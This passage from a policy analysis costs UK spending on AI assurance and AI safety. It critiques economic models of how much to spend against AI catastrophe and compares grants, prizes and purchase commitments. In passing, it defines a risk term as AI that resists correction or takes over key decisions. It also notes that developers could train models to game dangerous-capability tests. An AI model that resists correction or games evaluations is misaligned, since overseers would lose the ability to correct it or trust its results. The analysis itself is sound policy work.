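None of these changes matters as much as counting only a tenth of the output. Spreading the spending and including 2036 would together make it possible for the £3 billion programme to break even, but only if it caused 76% of the industry's output. The higher forecast of £18.8 billion doesn't help much either. The gap between the two forecasts has a present value of about £33 billion, and a tenth of that is £3.3 billion, so the programme would have to cause 90% of the gap to recover its cost.

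The £11 million fund would need to have a much smaller effect. At £80,000 per job, 0.4% of the industry's output is about 70 jobs in 2026, rising to about 310 in 2035. One successful measurement centre might plausibly make that much difference. But estimates of the industry's size are too rough to reveal an effect this small in its total output, so an evaluator would have to follow the firms that used the centre and compare them with similar firms that didn't.

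AISI's £240 million settlement and the extra £120 million would together need to generate about an eighth of the industry's output. That is a poor test of AISI because ministers fund it mainly to protect the public rather than to create work for assurance firms.

Even this calculation relies on GVA more than the Treasury allows. Officials may use GVA to explain why the government should act, but not to choose between options, because most programmes are too small to have a visible effect on the economy. A proper appraisal would look directly at what firms and hospitals gained, as the example of the 66 trusts does.

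### Could assurance speed up the use of AI?

An assurance programme could have a much larger return if it led the rest of the economy to use AI sooner or better. The government's central estimate is that AI could add £120 billion to the economy in 2030. That is worth about £107 billion in 2026 money at a 3% discount rate, so a £1 billion programme would break even if it raised the 2030 gain by just under 1%. A £3 billion programme would need to raise it by 2.8%. At the bottom of the government's range, £55 billion, the required increases are about 2% and 6%.

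These percentages may be too high because they count only one year's benefit. They may also be too low, because businesses have to pay for software and training before they gain anything from AI. If only half of the £120 billion were left after those costs, the £1 billion programme would need nearly 2%. The tenth from the earlier calculation does not apply here because the government based its estimate on higher productivity rather than on jobs in one industry.

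A rise of 1 or 2% would require one programme to cause over £1 billion of extra output in a single year, across industries from banking to farming, even though it sounds much easier than causing a third of one industry's output. Whether that is realistic depends on how much assurance affects people's decisions to use AI.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes assurance as "unlocking widespread adoption", but its 2024 study did not follow firms to see whether those that bought assurance went on to use more AI. The study combined an economic analysis of the market with a survey of 1,347 business leaders, interviews with 30 more, and public focus groups. Only 44% of the business leaders surveyed felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing UK rules, and limited understanding of assurance was one of the main reasons. Firms that are not comfortable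 doing this might well delay using AI, and good assurance might help them.

A simple comparison of firms would also fail to show whether assurance leads them to use more AI. Firms that use a lot of AI have more systems to check, so they would buy more assurance even if it had no effect on their plans. Any study that found assurance and AI use growing together would have to show which caused the other.

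The study does suggest that an effect is most likely for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis. Members of the public wanted more information about assurance for these uses and thought it unnecessary for low-risk ones. A hospital may therefore need evidence to persuade patients and doctors to accept AI, while an office that uses AI to summarise meetings probably does not. If the effect is confined to high-risk uses, it applies to only part of the £120 billion.

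People in the focus groups also judged technology by shortcuts, including familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. A certificate backed by poor testing could therefore increase the use of AI without making the public better off, and a serious failure might later put people off good products as well.

Assurance can also slow adoption. Cyber security certification often took many months, and the hospital trusts' separate checks added to the work of buying chest-scan software. A shared report might have saved the trusts time, but another compulsory form would have delayed them further.

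Small delays would be expensive if they affected every use of AI. If AI's contribution rises steadily to £120 billion over the five years to 2030, it grows by £24 billion a year. Bringing that growth forward by about two weeks would be worth £1 billion in each year, and delaying it by two weeks would cost the same. The delays caused by a badly designed programme could therefore cost more than running it.

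Delaying an AI tool to test it can be worthwhile. Suppose a tool would save a hospital £20,000 a month, and testing it takes three months and costs £40,000. Including the lost savings, testing costs the hospital £100,000. If there is a one-in-five chance that the test will find a fault that would have cost £600,000, the expected saving is £120,000, so the hospital should test. If the same test takes six months, the total cost rises to £160,000 and testing is no longer worthwhile. Faster testing can therefore be as valuable as better testing, and a programme that made good evidence quicker to obtain could improve both safety and adoption.

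The government could learn more by running an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the hospital trusts receive a shared package of test results for an AI tool and the others assemble their own. Researchers would record how long each trust took to sign a contract, whether it was still using the tool a year later, and how many faults appeared. With only 33 trusts in each group, the experiment would miss a small effect, but it might detect a difference of several months in the time taken to sign a contract.

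## How much is it worth spending to reduce the risk of catastrophe?

Preventing a catastrophe could be worth far more than any growth in the assurance industry. At the value the UK government puts on preventing a road death, a reduction of one in 100,000 in the chance of a disaster that kills everyone in the country is worth about £1.4 billion. Some economists recommend spending several per cent of national income on making AI safe. These calculations estimate what a reduction in risk would be worth, but there is much less evidence that any particular programme would achieve one.

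### The value of a small reduction in risk

Suppose 100,000 people each face a one-in-100,000 chance of dying on a dangerous road, and each would pay £20 to remove that risk. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this £2 million the value of a prevented fatality.

HM Treasury stresses that this is not the value of a life. It applies only to small changes in risk, and officials should not use it in an emergency or a rescue. The reason is that, at the same rate as the £20, removing a one-in-two chance of death would cost each person £1 million, which most people do not have.

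The Department for Transport publishes the official value in its *TAG data book*. It was about £2 million in 2018, according to *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society*, a letter to a transport magazine (Francis, 2018). Prices have risen since, so £2 million is a cautious round number for 2026.

About 69 million people live in the UK. If a programme cuts the chance that all of them die by one in 100,000, the expected saving is:

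69 million ÷ 100,000 = 690 lives

690 × £2 million ≈ £1.4 billion

At £2.5 million a life, the same reduction would be worth £1.7 billion. At the figure American agencies use, about $10 million (£7.5 million), it would be worth £5.2 billion. The British figure also relies on a rather old method of measuring what people would pay, which had not changed since 1997, according to TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*. Departments also differ in how they value risks to life, and *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework that would make their decisions more consistent.

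The £1.4 billion is not money that the Treasury would get back. It represents what people would give up to be safer.

The calculation also treats a catastrophe as 690 separate deaths. Many people would consider the loss of everyone at once much worse, because it would also prevent future generations from existing. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often argue for prevention on these grounds. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reply that a democratic government can't use this argument to set policy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

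AISI is a useful test of that claim. Its £240 million settlement and the extra £120 million would break even, before discounting, if they saved an expected 180 lives in the UK. AISI could do this by cutting either the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by about one in 383,000, or the chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people by 1.8 percentage points.

### Jones's model

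*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large, so Jones, a Stanford economist, asks whether similar spending on AI safety would make sense.

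A rough estimate multiplies the value of a life by the risk of death. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the catastrophe would come in 10 to 20 years, people could spread that amount over the period by spending 5–10% of their income each year. This assumes the spending would remove the whole risk.

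The full model drops this assumption. One person, who stands for the whole population, divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of the ten years, a catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. The person chooses the spending that maximises:

u(c) + (1 − risk) × β × V

Here *u(c)* is the benefit of consumption now, *V* is the value of the person's remaining life if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and β discounts that value because it comes later. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

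The risk starts at 1%, and half of it would remain however much people spent. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest, another year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. After people have spent *g* years' GDP in total:

risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^g)

With these assumptions, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows how changing one assumption affects the recommended share.

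| Assumption | Baseline | Lower value | Share of GDP | Higher value | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of that removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m | 8.3% | $15m | 20.2% |
| Years until the catastrophe | 10 | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

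If the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present population, the share rises to 29.5%.

More effective spending can reduce the recommended share, because less money is then enough to achieve most of the possible reduction in risk. But the best choice is to spend nothing if money is five times less effective than in the baseline, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he could not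 say exactly what the right number was.

### Why the shares look too high

By a simple check, the baseline recommendation costs about four times what it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 for each American. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

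The model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If the cost includes all ten years, the first dollar of safety spending yields only about 42 cents of benefit, and the baseline recommendation falls to zero. Justifying a share of 15.8% would then require a risk of about 10% instead of 1%.

This does not show that governments should spend nothing. In the model, the first million dollars removes barely more risk per dollar than the next hundred billion. In practice, a government can start with the cheapest and most promising work, such as testing models for dangerous flaws that nobody else has looked for. A small programme might be an excellent investment even if spending a tenth of GDP would be a terrible one, but we can't use the model to estimate how good the small programme would be.

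### Paying for certainty

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even larger figures. The title refers to the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanently leaves people without control over their future. They imagine AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and break the probability of doom into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

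In this formula, *p₁* is the chance that such AI arrives, and *p₂* is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. *p₃* is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. *p₄* is the chance that its goals are good at first but it resists correction when they later turn out to be wrong. If all four are 50%, the probability of doom is about 19%.

The paper then calculates how much consumption a planner who wants the best for humanity would give up, every year forever, to guarantee a good outcome. In the good outcome, AI runs a fully automated economy that might grow by 30% a year. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption.

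In the low-risk case, there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance that uncorrectable AI causes extinction 50 years later. The planner would still pay at least 10% of consumption a year. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the planner would pay about 25%.

The low-risk case has a total risk of about 2% because it assumes that AI has already taken over. That is far above the estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts the probability of doom below 0.01%, yet Growiec and Prettner present the result as holding even for his estimates. In the paper's illustration of LeCun's view, the chance of a takeover is only one in 200. Including that chance in the calculation reduces the payment from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%.

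The planner's payment also removes the risk completely. If paying only halved the risk, the planner would be willing to pay about 13% instead of 25%. Unlike Jones's model, the paper has no equation that relates spending to risk reduction.

The results also depend heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer. The planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for 30% growth under the setting used for the payments above, but no more than 0.28% under the setting that Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic. People disagree about this setting, and studies of how individuals save or take financial risks may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction.

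The paper concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety. It compares its results with an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. That estimate is now out of date, since AISI alone plans to spend £60 million (about $80 million) a year. The world may well still spend too little, but even if a guaranteed solution would be worth a large payment, that does not show how much to spend on research that might fail.

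### Why a firm might stop at 37%

A well-known result in cyber security seems to point towards much smaller budgets. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under certain assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the Gordon-Loeb model to controlling what AI agents do.

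Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of a breach that would cost it £10 million, so its expected loss is £1 million. Each extra pound of security removes a little less risk than the one before. In one version of the model, if the firm spends *z* pounds, its remaining expected loss is:

£1 million × e^(−kz)

The number *k* measures how effective the spending is. The firm should keep spending until another £1 prevents only £1 of expected loss. If *a* is the loss that the first £1 prevents, the best budget as a share of the expected loss is:

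ln(a) ÷ a

| Loss prevented by the first £1 | Best budget |
|---|---|
| £1.00 | £0 |
| £1.50 | £270,000 |
| £2.72 | £368,000 |
| £10.00 | £230,000 |
| £100.00 | £46,000 |

The budget is never more than £368,000, or about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. The firm should buy only a little of any security that works badly, or that works so well that a little is enough.

Jones's equation for risk has the same form, which is another reason to doubt his baseline. The spending he recommends totals 1.58 years of GDP, but the expected loss it could prevent is worth only about 0.6 years of GDP.

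The 37% limit depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the only useful protection is a £900,000 system that would remove the whole £1 million expected loss. The firm should buy it, even though it costs 90% of the expected loss.

The limit does not directly cap a government's spending either, because the firm counts only its own losses. If the breach would also cause customers an expected £9 million of harm, the total expected loss is £10 million. The same rule would then allow up to £3.7 million of spending, far more than the firm could justify to its shareholders. The gap is even wider for a catastrophe because, however many people die, an AI developer can lose no more than the company is worth.

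Expected loss may also be the wrong measure when a country could lose everything. A firm can survive a bad year, and its owners can spread their money across many firms, but a country can't insure itself against extinction. In HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom advise officials assessing the largest projects not to rely too much on standard discount rates and to look directly at the effect on people's welfare.

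A 1% chance that everyone in the UK dies is an expected loss of about £1.4 trillion. The spending limit is 37% of that, or about £500 billion, which is far above current budgets.

### Experts disagree about the risk

All these calculations depend on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner list estimates ranging from below 0.01% to above 95%. The experts have no record of similar events to learn from, and studying AI for a living doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on the world.

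The Treasury has no figure for AI either. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the old 3.5% discount rate included 1% a year for "catastrophic risk". That 1% covers any upheaval that could wipe out a project's benefits, such as a major war, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of the danger from AI.

Supporters of more spending can reply that even a low estimate may justify it. The next table shows what AISI would have to achieve to justify its £360 million on this basis alone, using estimates that Growiec and Prettner report.

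| Chance of catastrophe | Source of the estimate | Part of the risk AISI would have to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | The philosopher Toby Ord, for AI by 2100 | 1 part in 38,000 |
| 3% | Metaculus, a forecasting website, for AI by 2100 | 1 part in 11,500 |
| 0.38% | "Superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting | 1 part in 1,500 |
| 0.01% | The upper limit of Yann LeCun's estimate | 1 part in 38 |

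Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate could easily think AISI is worth its budget. To reach the same conclusion, someone who agrees with LeCun would need to believe that one British institute could remove nearly 3% of the world's risk, which is much harder to accept. That person might still support AISI for its work on smaller dangers, such as cyber attacks.

But this reply also makes spending too easy to justify. People proposing almost any project connected with AI safety could claim that it would remove one part in 11,500 of the risk, and nobody could check. If two research teams each ask for £360 million, a minister cannot use the table to choose between them.

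### People may be scarcer than money

Safety researchers may be as scarce as frontier auditors, so a larger budget might mostly raise their pay. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people want) in 2022. Suppose each cost £250,000 a year, for a total of £100 million. If doubling that budget attracted only 40 more people and the rest of the extra money went on higher pay, each additional researcher would cost £2.5 million a year.

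The field has grown since then, and AISI's growth suggests that recruitment is possible without matching private companies' pay. Money can also buy computing power and train new researchers, though training takes years. Leading AI companies also hope to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. If that works, computing power could make up for part of the shortage of researchers, but someone would still have to check the results.

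The Treasury assumes that every new worker leaves another job. If a safety researcher used to make AI models more powerful, leaving that job might itself reduce the risk a little. The effect would be small if the company quickly hired a replacement.

### Safety research can speed up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots much more useful and profitable. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) also allows for the possibility that safety work advances capability.

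Suppose a programme's safeguards cut the chance of catastrophe by three in 100,000, but its discoveries also help developers build dangerous systems sooner, which raises the chance by one in 100,000. The net reduction is two in 100,000, a third less than the safeguards alone would achieve. If the discoveries raised the chance by four in 100,000 instead, the programme would increase the overall risk.

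A funder can reduce this problem by choosing work that developers are less likely to use to improve their models. Accident records and security checks probably do little to make models more capable. Tests of dangerous abilities might do more, because a developer could train its models to score well on them unless the testers keep the questions secret.

Faster progress also has benefits, since more capable AI could cure diseases and raise incomes. A full appraisal would count these benefits, but a programme that promised safety and mostly delivered faster growth would not be doing what the government paid for.

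### Does the money reduce the risk?

The biggest gap in the evidence is how much spending reduces risk. Jones assumes, without deriving the figure from data, that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk. In his random runs, he varies this share from zero to 99%. Gan's results also rest on scenario judgements rather than estimated probabilities.

The £1.4 billion at the start of this section is the value of success, so officials have to estimate how likely the programme is to succeed before comparing that figure with a budget. Similarly, a person with a fatal illness might give up everything for a cure, but would still need to know how likely an untested pill was to work before deciding how much to pay for it.

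Whether an AI programme is worth funding also depends on what else the money could do. A £360 million road scheme that would almost certainly save 200 lives would be better value than an AI programme of the same cost that is expected to save 180 lives, if that estimate is a guess. The AI programme might save far more than 180 lives, or none.

The government can deal with this uncertainty by spending the money in stages. For very uncertain projects, HM Treasury recommends real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to change course as new information arrives. Suppose a £1 billion programme has a 20% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by one in 50,000, worth about £2.8 billion, and an 80% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected benefit is only about £550 million, so the government should not fund it.

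Now suppose a £50 million pilot would reveal whether the programme works. The government would pay for the full programme only if the pilot succeeded:

0.2 × (£2.76 billion − £1 billion) − £50 million ≈ £300 million

The pilot turns an expected loss of about £450 million into an expected gain of about £300 million, because in most cases the government stops after spending £50 million.

No pilot could observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so officials would have to measure something else, such as how long it takes to break AI developers' safeguards. They could give some safeguards an extra round of public testing, then ask independent attackers to break both these and similar safeguards tested only by their developers. If the publicly tested safeguards took ten hours to break and the others took eight, the testing would have made an attack harder. To estimate how many lives those two hours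 would save, officials would still have to judge how likely the delay would be to make attackers give up. HM Treasury warns that estimating such probabilities can make an analysis look more precise than it is.

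## Should governments fund research or create buyers for it?

When a government can't tell whether a project will succeed, it can still choose who loses money if the project fails. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for work before anyone knows the result, while pull funding, such as a prize, pays only for success. Pull funding works best when the government can describe exactly what it wants, which is often difficult in AI assurance. Governments can also create buyers without spending much themselves by requiring companies to pay for assurance.

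### One problem, three ways to pay

Suppose a tester keeps a secret set of mammograms for checking AI tools. If a developer has trained its tool on the same images, the tool's score will be too high. The developer won't reveal its training data and the tester won't reveal the images, so they need a way to find out whether the two sets overlap without learning anything else.

One simple method is for each side to convert its images into codes and compare the codes. Identical images produce identical codes, and a code is hard to turn back into an image. But a slightly cropped image would produce a different code, and the developer could leave out some of its training data. The hard part is proving that the data it submitted are the data it used.

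Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed a £10 million prize for tools that would let developers or auditors prove facts about a model without exposing private information. To compare a prize with other ways of paying, suppose each research team needs £1 million and has a one-in-five chance of success.

With grants, the government could pay eight teams £8 million. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

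1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 83%

To fund research, the government needs only a research question and a way to choose applicants, but it loses the whole £8 million if every team fails. It may also choose badly. If four of the eight teams have no realistic chance, the probability that at least one team succeeds falls to 59%.

With a £10 million prize for the first team to succeed, the teams pay for the research themselves. If *n* equally good teams enter, each can expect to win on average:

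£10 million × (1 − 0.8^n) ÷ n

With eight teams, each wins £1.04 million on average, just above what it spends. A ninth team would lower that to £0.96 million, below what each spends, so eight teams enter and the chance of success is again 83%. The government pays £8.3 million on average, slightly more than with grants. In return, it pays nothing if every team fails, and teams that know they have no chance stay away.

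This assumes investors don't mind risk. If they want an expected £2 for every £1 they put in, only one team enters, and the chance of success falls to 20%. To attract eight teams, the government would have to offer about £19 million and would pay £16 million on average, twice the cost of the grants.

A prize also needs a test to decide who has won. The judges might hide 1,000 of the tester's images in a training set, alter some of them, and require the winner to find 95%. If they don't alter any, they could award £10 million to a tool that any determined cheat could fool by altering the images.

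An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that meets a specification once someone has made it. Here, the government could promise £40,000 towards each of the first 250 checks, as long as the customer pays another £10,000. It would again spend at most £10 million. If only 20 customers want a check, it would pay £800,000, whereas a prize would pay the full amount even if hardly anyone used the tool.

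| | Grant | Prize | Advance market commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses money if the research fails? | Taxpayers | The teams and their investors | The suppliers and their investors |
| What must the government specify? | A research question | A test that decides the winner | The product, the price and the quantity |
| When does the government pay? | Before or during the work | After a successful demonstration | As customers buy the product |
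| What is the main danger? | Choosing weak projects | Rewarding something nobody uses | Promising to buy the wrong thing |

Governments can combine these methods. A small firm might use a grant to build a prototype, then raise private money to compete for a prize.

### A vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment paid for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the disease was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in the developing world. That year five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help supply the vaccine to poorer countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who all helped design the scheme, describe how it worked in *Advance Market Commitments*.

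A company that took part had to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. Its share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much it promised to make:

share = promised doses a year ÷ 200 million

GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, which earned each of them 15% of the fund, or $225 million, paid as a bonus on their early doses. If the scheme had offered the bonus without requiring a set capacity, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

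By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries. By the time Kremer and colleagues wrote, more than 150 million children had received it, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The price had fallen to $2.90 a dose, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was paying $137.

By these figures, the vaccine was good value, but some of the benefit might have come without the commitment. Several pneumococcal vaccines were already in late-stage trials, and their makers might have sold them to poorer countries anyway. To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the rollout with that of a vaccine against rotavirus, which the same international body, Gavi, helped countries buy without an advance market commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. Had it spread at the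 rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

A comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence, because the two may have spread at different speeds for reasons unrelated to the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, recommends further checks on the paper's estimates. But the vaccine prevented so much illness for the money that the commitment would have been worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of speeding up the vaccine's spread.

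### Rockets and chips

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways offer much thinner evidence for prizes. They cite NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge, a contest for rockets that could take off and land vertically, which awarded $2 million and led to $20 million of investment. That investment was a cost, and some of the teams might have built rockets anyway. Judges could also see whether a rocket had landed, which is much easier than judging whether an AI system is trustworthy.

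The UK is trying its own advance market commitment for AI chips. In November 2025 the government promised to spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers once companies had met a required standard (UK government, 2025). DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised this to £150 million and added £250 million for other specialised chips. The department planned to award the £150 million in summer 2026.

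The government needs the chips for a £750 million supercomputer, so it will use what it buys and can measure how fast the chips run. But the plan doesn't require it to buy British chips, according to Raconteur's *UK AI funding*. An assurance scheme would also have to choose whether to require British suppliers, because opening the competition to foreign companies might produce a better tool but a smaller British industry.

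### When the target is hard to define

Vaccine makers knew what they had to produce. Gavi's *AMC process and design evaluation* refers to a forecast of demand and a "target product profile", which sets out the properties a vaccine must have. A government that wants companies to "make AI agents safe" has neither. If it asked for a high score on a particular test, developers might improve the score without making the agents safer.

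Companies may also try to influence the specification. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms with a nearly finished product have a strong reason to lobby for terms that suit it and exclude rivals. This could be a bigger problem in AI assurance because there are so few experts that the government might need those same firms to help write the specification.

One solution is to have people try to break the products. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Arena RFP* describes a research programme on the security of AI agents, with a live "arena" where attackers try to defeat tools built by other participants, so the organisers don't have to predict every attack. A prize could go to whichever tool survived longest, although survival time would be a poor guide to security if the best attackers stayed away.

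The vaccine scheme's long contracts would be a poor model too. Tests of AI models go out of date so quickly that a government that promised to buy one for ten years would mostly be paying for an obsolete test. Capacity also matters less for software than for vaccines, because software costs almost nothing to copy, but it still matters for audits that take weeks of an expert's time.

Setting the right price is difficult in both fields. Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 a dose was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse, because the harm from losing the vaccine would have far outweighed the donors' savings. The same reasoning supports a generous price for a tool that might prevent a biological attack, but not for one that saves auditors a few hours.

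An advance market commitment is also a poor way to pay for something that everyone can use for free. AISI's Inspect, for example, has no sales to subsidise. A grant would suit this kind of work better, as would a prize that required the winner to publish everything.

### What happened to the 2024 proposal

In July 2024 Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed a programme for assurance technology that used both kinds of funding. AISI would give £10 million in grants to early-stage projects. The government would invest an initial £50 million in pull funding, with donors adding more, and publish a three-year plan for making safety standards compulsory. They worried that companies would not invest while regulation was uncertain and demand was weak.

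The proposal predicts that start-ups will be the main competitors for the pull funding, because large companies have safer ways to make money. Start-ups are more willing to take risks, but they find it harder to pay for a year or two of research with no guarantee of reward. The seed grants would help them pay for that research, so the grants and the pull funding would work better together than separately.

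The government has since done something related to most of the proposal, though it is unclear whether the proposal influenced it.

| Proposal in 2024 | What the government did | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| £10m in seed grants from AISI | AISI ran several research grant schemes, and the government set up an £11m assurance fund | Partly |
| Free use of public computers for assurance researchers and companies | Selected AI start-ups could get up to 1 million hours of processor time, with assurance among the priorities | Fairly close |
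| A study of barriers, to match each technology with a type of pull funding | A 2025 roadmap examined the barriers to third-party assurance | Partly |
| £50m in pull funding for assurance | A £180m scheme buys AI research and development of many kinds | Partly |
| A three-year plan for compulsory standards | The 2025 roadmap began work on voluntary professional standards | Not close |

AISI's grants had a different purpose from the seed funding that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) describes a competition for research on how society can prepare for AI, rather than on making models safer. In 2025 AISI opened a Challenge Fund for work on safeguards, control, alignment and infrastructure resilience, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund*. Neither scheme mainly aimed to help companies turn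 an assurance tool into a product. The £11 million assurance fund had that aim, but nearly all its money seems to have gone to a measurement centre.

Ministers have also shown more interest in prizes, though not for assurance. The autumn 2026 Budget included £15 million for an AI Challenge Prize that will focus on healthcare at first, according to techUK.

### The Sovereign AI procurement scheme

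The largest of these schemes comes from Sovereign AI, the government unit that invests in British AI companies. The scheme launched on 31 August 2026 with £100 million, as HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced, and grew to £180 million after the Budget.

The scheme combines push and pull funding. Like a buyer, the government describes a problem and chooses a supplier. But it pays the company to develop and test something that may not work, as it would with a grant. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) says contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and most will probably be around £1–3 million. Companies keep the rights to what they invent, and they don't need a minimum turnover or cash reserve. Some can get money upfront, which removes one of the main obstacles a prize would create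 for a small firm.

The contracts cover work before wider deployment, so a company with a successful pilot still needs customers. An advance market commitment would give it more certainty, because the government would already have promised to buy the finished product.

The scheme began with four challenges, on the NHS, defence, computing efficiency and AI agents. If they shared £180 million equally, the agents challenge would get £45 million, close to the £50 million proposed in 2024 for all assurance technology. But Sovereign AI plans to add more challenges, so its share could be much smaller.

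The challenge on agents is a partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page asks for ways to help an organisation's head of security judge the risks of using a particular agent in a given setting. Companies can also propose ways to reduce those risks through monitoring, controls or system design. Solutions should be "evidence-based, operational, and ideally automated", and products that can spread widely, such as those based on open-source software, have an advantage.

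This description would be far too loose for a prize, because two companies could meet it with products that nobody could compare. It is more reasonable for a research contract, where officials can use their judgement and change direction as they learn. They could still set a measurable goal. For example, the Centre could build 100 test systems, put a known weakness in half of them, and record how many of the weaknesses each product found and how often it raised a false alarm.

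The first two awards, on 2 December 2026, went to other challenges. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* reports that Arondite, a defence company, won £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces change AI models without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword, which won £2 million to make AI models cheaper for the government to run, aims to halve the cost per unit of AI output within 18 months, a target officials can easily check.

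Together, the two contracts are worth less than 3% of the £180 million, so it is too early to judge the scheme. The next round opens on 7 December. According to HTN, a health technology news site, the government is using the first competitions partly to test how well the scheme works.

When the government knows what it needs, it can buy it. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, describes a £545,000 contract to design and build tests of how well AI models carry out cyber attacks. A purchase like this gives a specialist firm income and the government a tool it can use straight away.

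### Demand from compulsory standards

The government could create far more demand by making assurance compulsory. A standard describes what an organisation, product or process should be like, and certification confirms that it meets the standard. Accreditation, which UKAS provides in the UK, confirms that the people who certify or test are competent.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways compare compulsory AI standards with limits on emissions, which led companies to invest in cleaner technology. They argue that just requiring companies to report emissions would have achieved much less. They also point to the EU's AI Act, which makes developers of the riskiest general-purpose models test them, reduce risks, record serious incidents and protect their systems from attack. Companies will need tools and advice to do these things, and the government doesn't have to pay for them.

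Somebody still has to pay, though, and the benefit depends on the quality of the work. Suppose a law makes 1,000 companies buy an audit and, as in the earlier example, a careful one costs £50,000 and a superficial one £5,000. If one in five careful audits finds a fault that would have cost £300,000, the companies and their customers together spend £50 million and avoid £60 million of harm. But if the law also accepts superficial audits that find nothing, and every company chooses one, they spend £5 million and avoid no harm.

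The assurance industry would grow whether or not the law worked, so its growth wouldn't show that the law had worked. Regulators would have to check the audits, for example by repeating a random sample of them, as researchers did in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

A buyer can also learn little from an accurate certificate. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A company could follow that standard and still sell a mammography tool with the wrong threshold for one hospital's scanners. If the hospital took the certificate as proof that the tool worked, it might skip the local test that would reveal the problem.

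The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology decided to start quality assurance with people instead of processes or firms. Certified methods would be slow to change, and assurers often combine methods differently for each client. Accrediting whole firms was also difficult because their services vary so much. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* notes that accreditation would rely on technical standards that are few and narrow.

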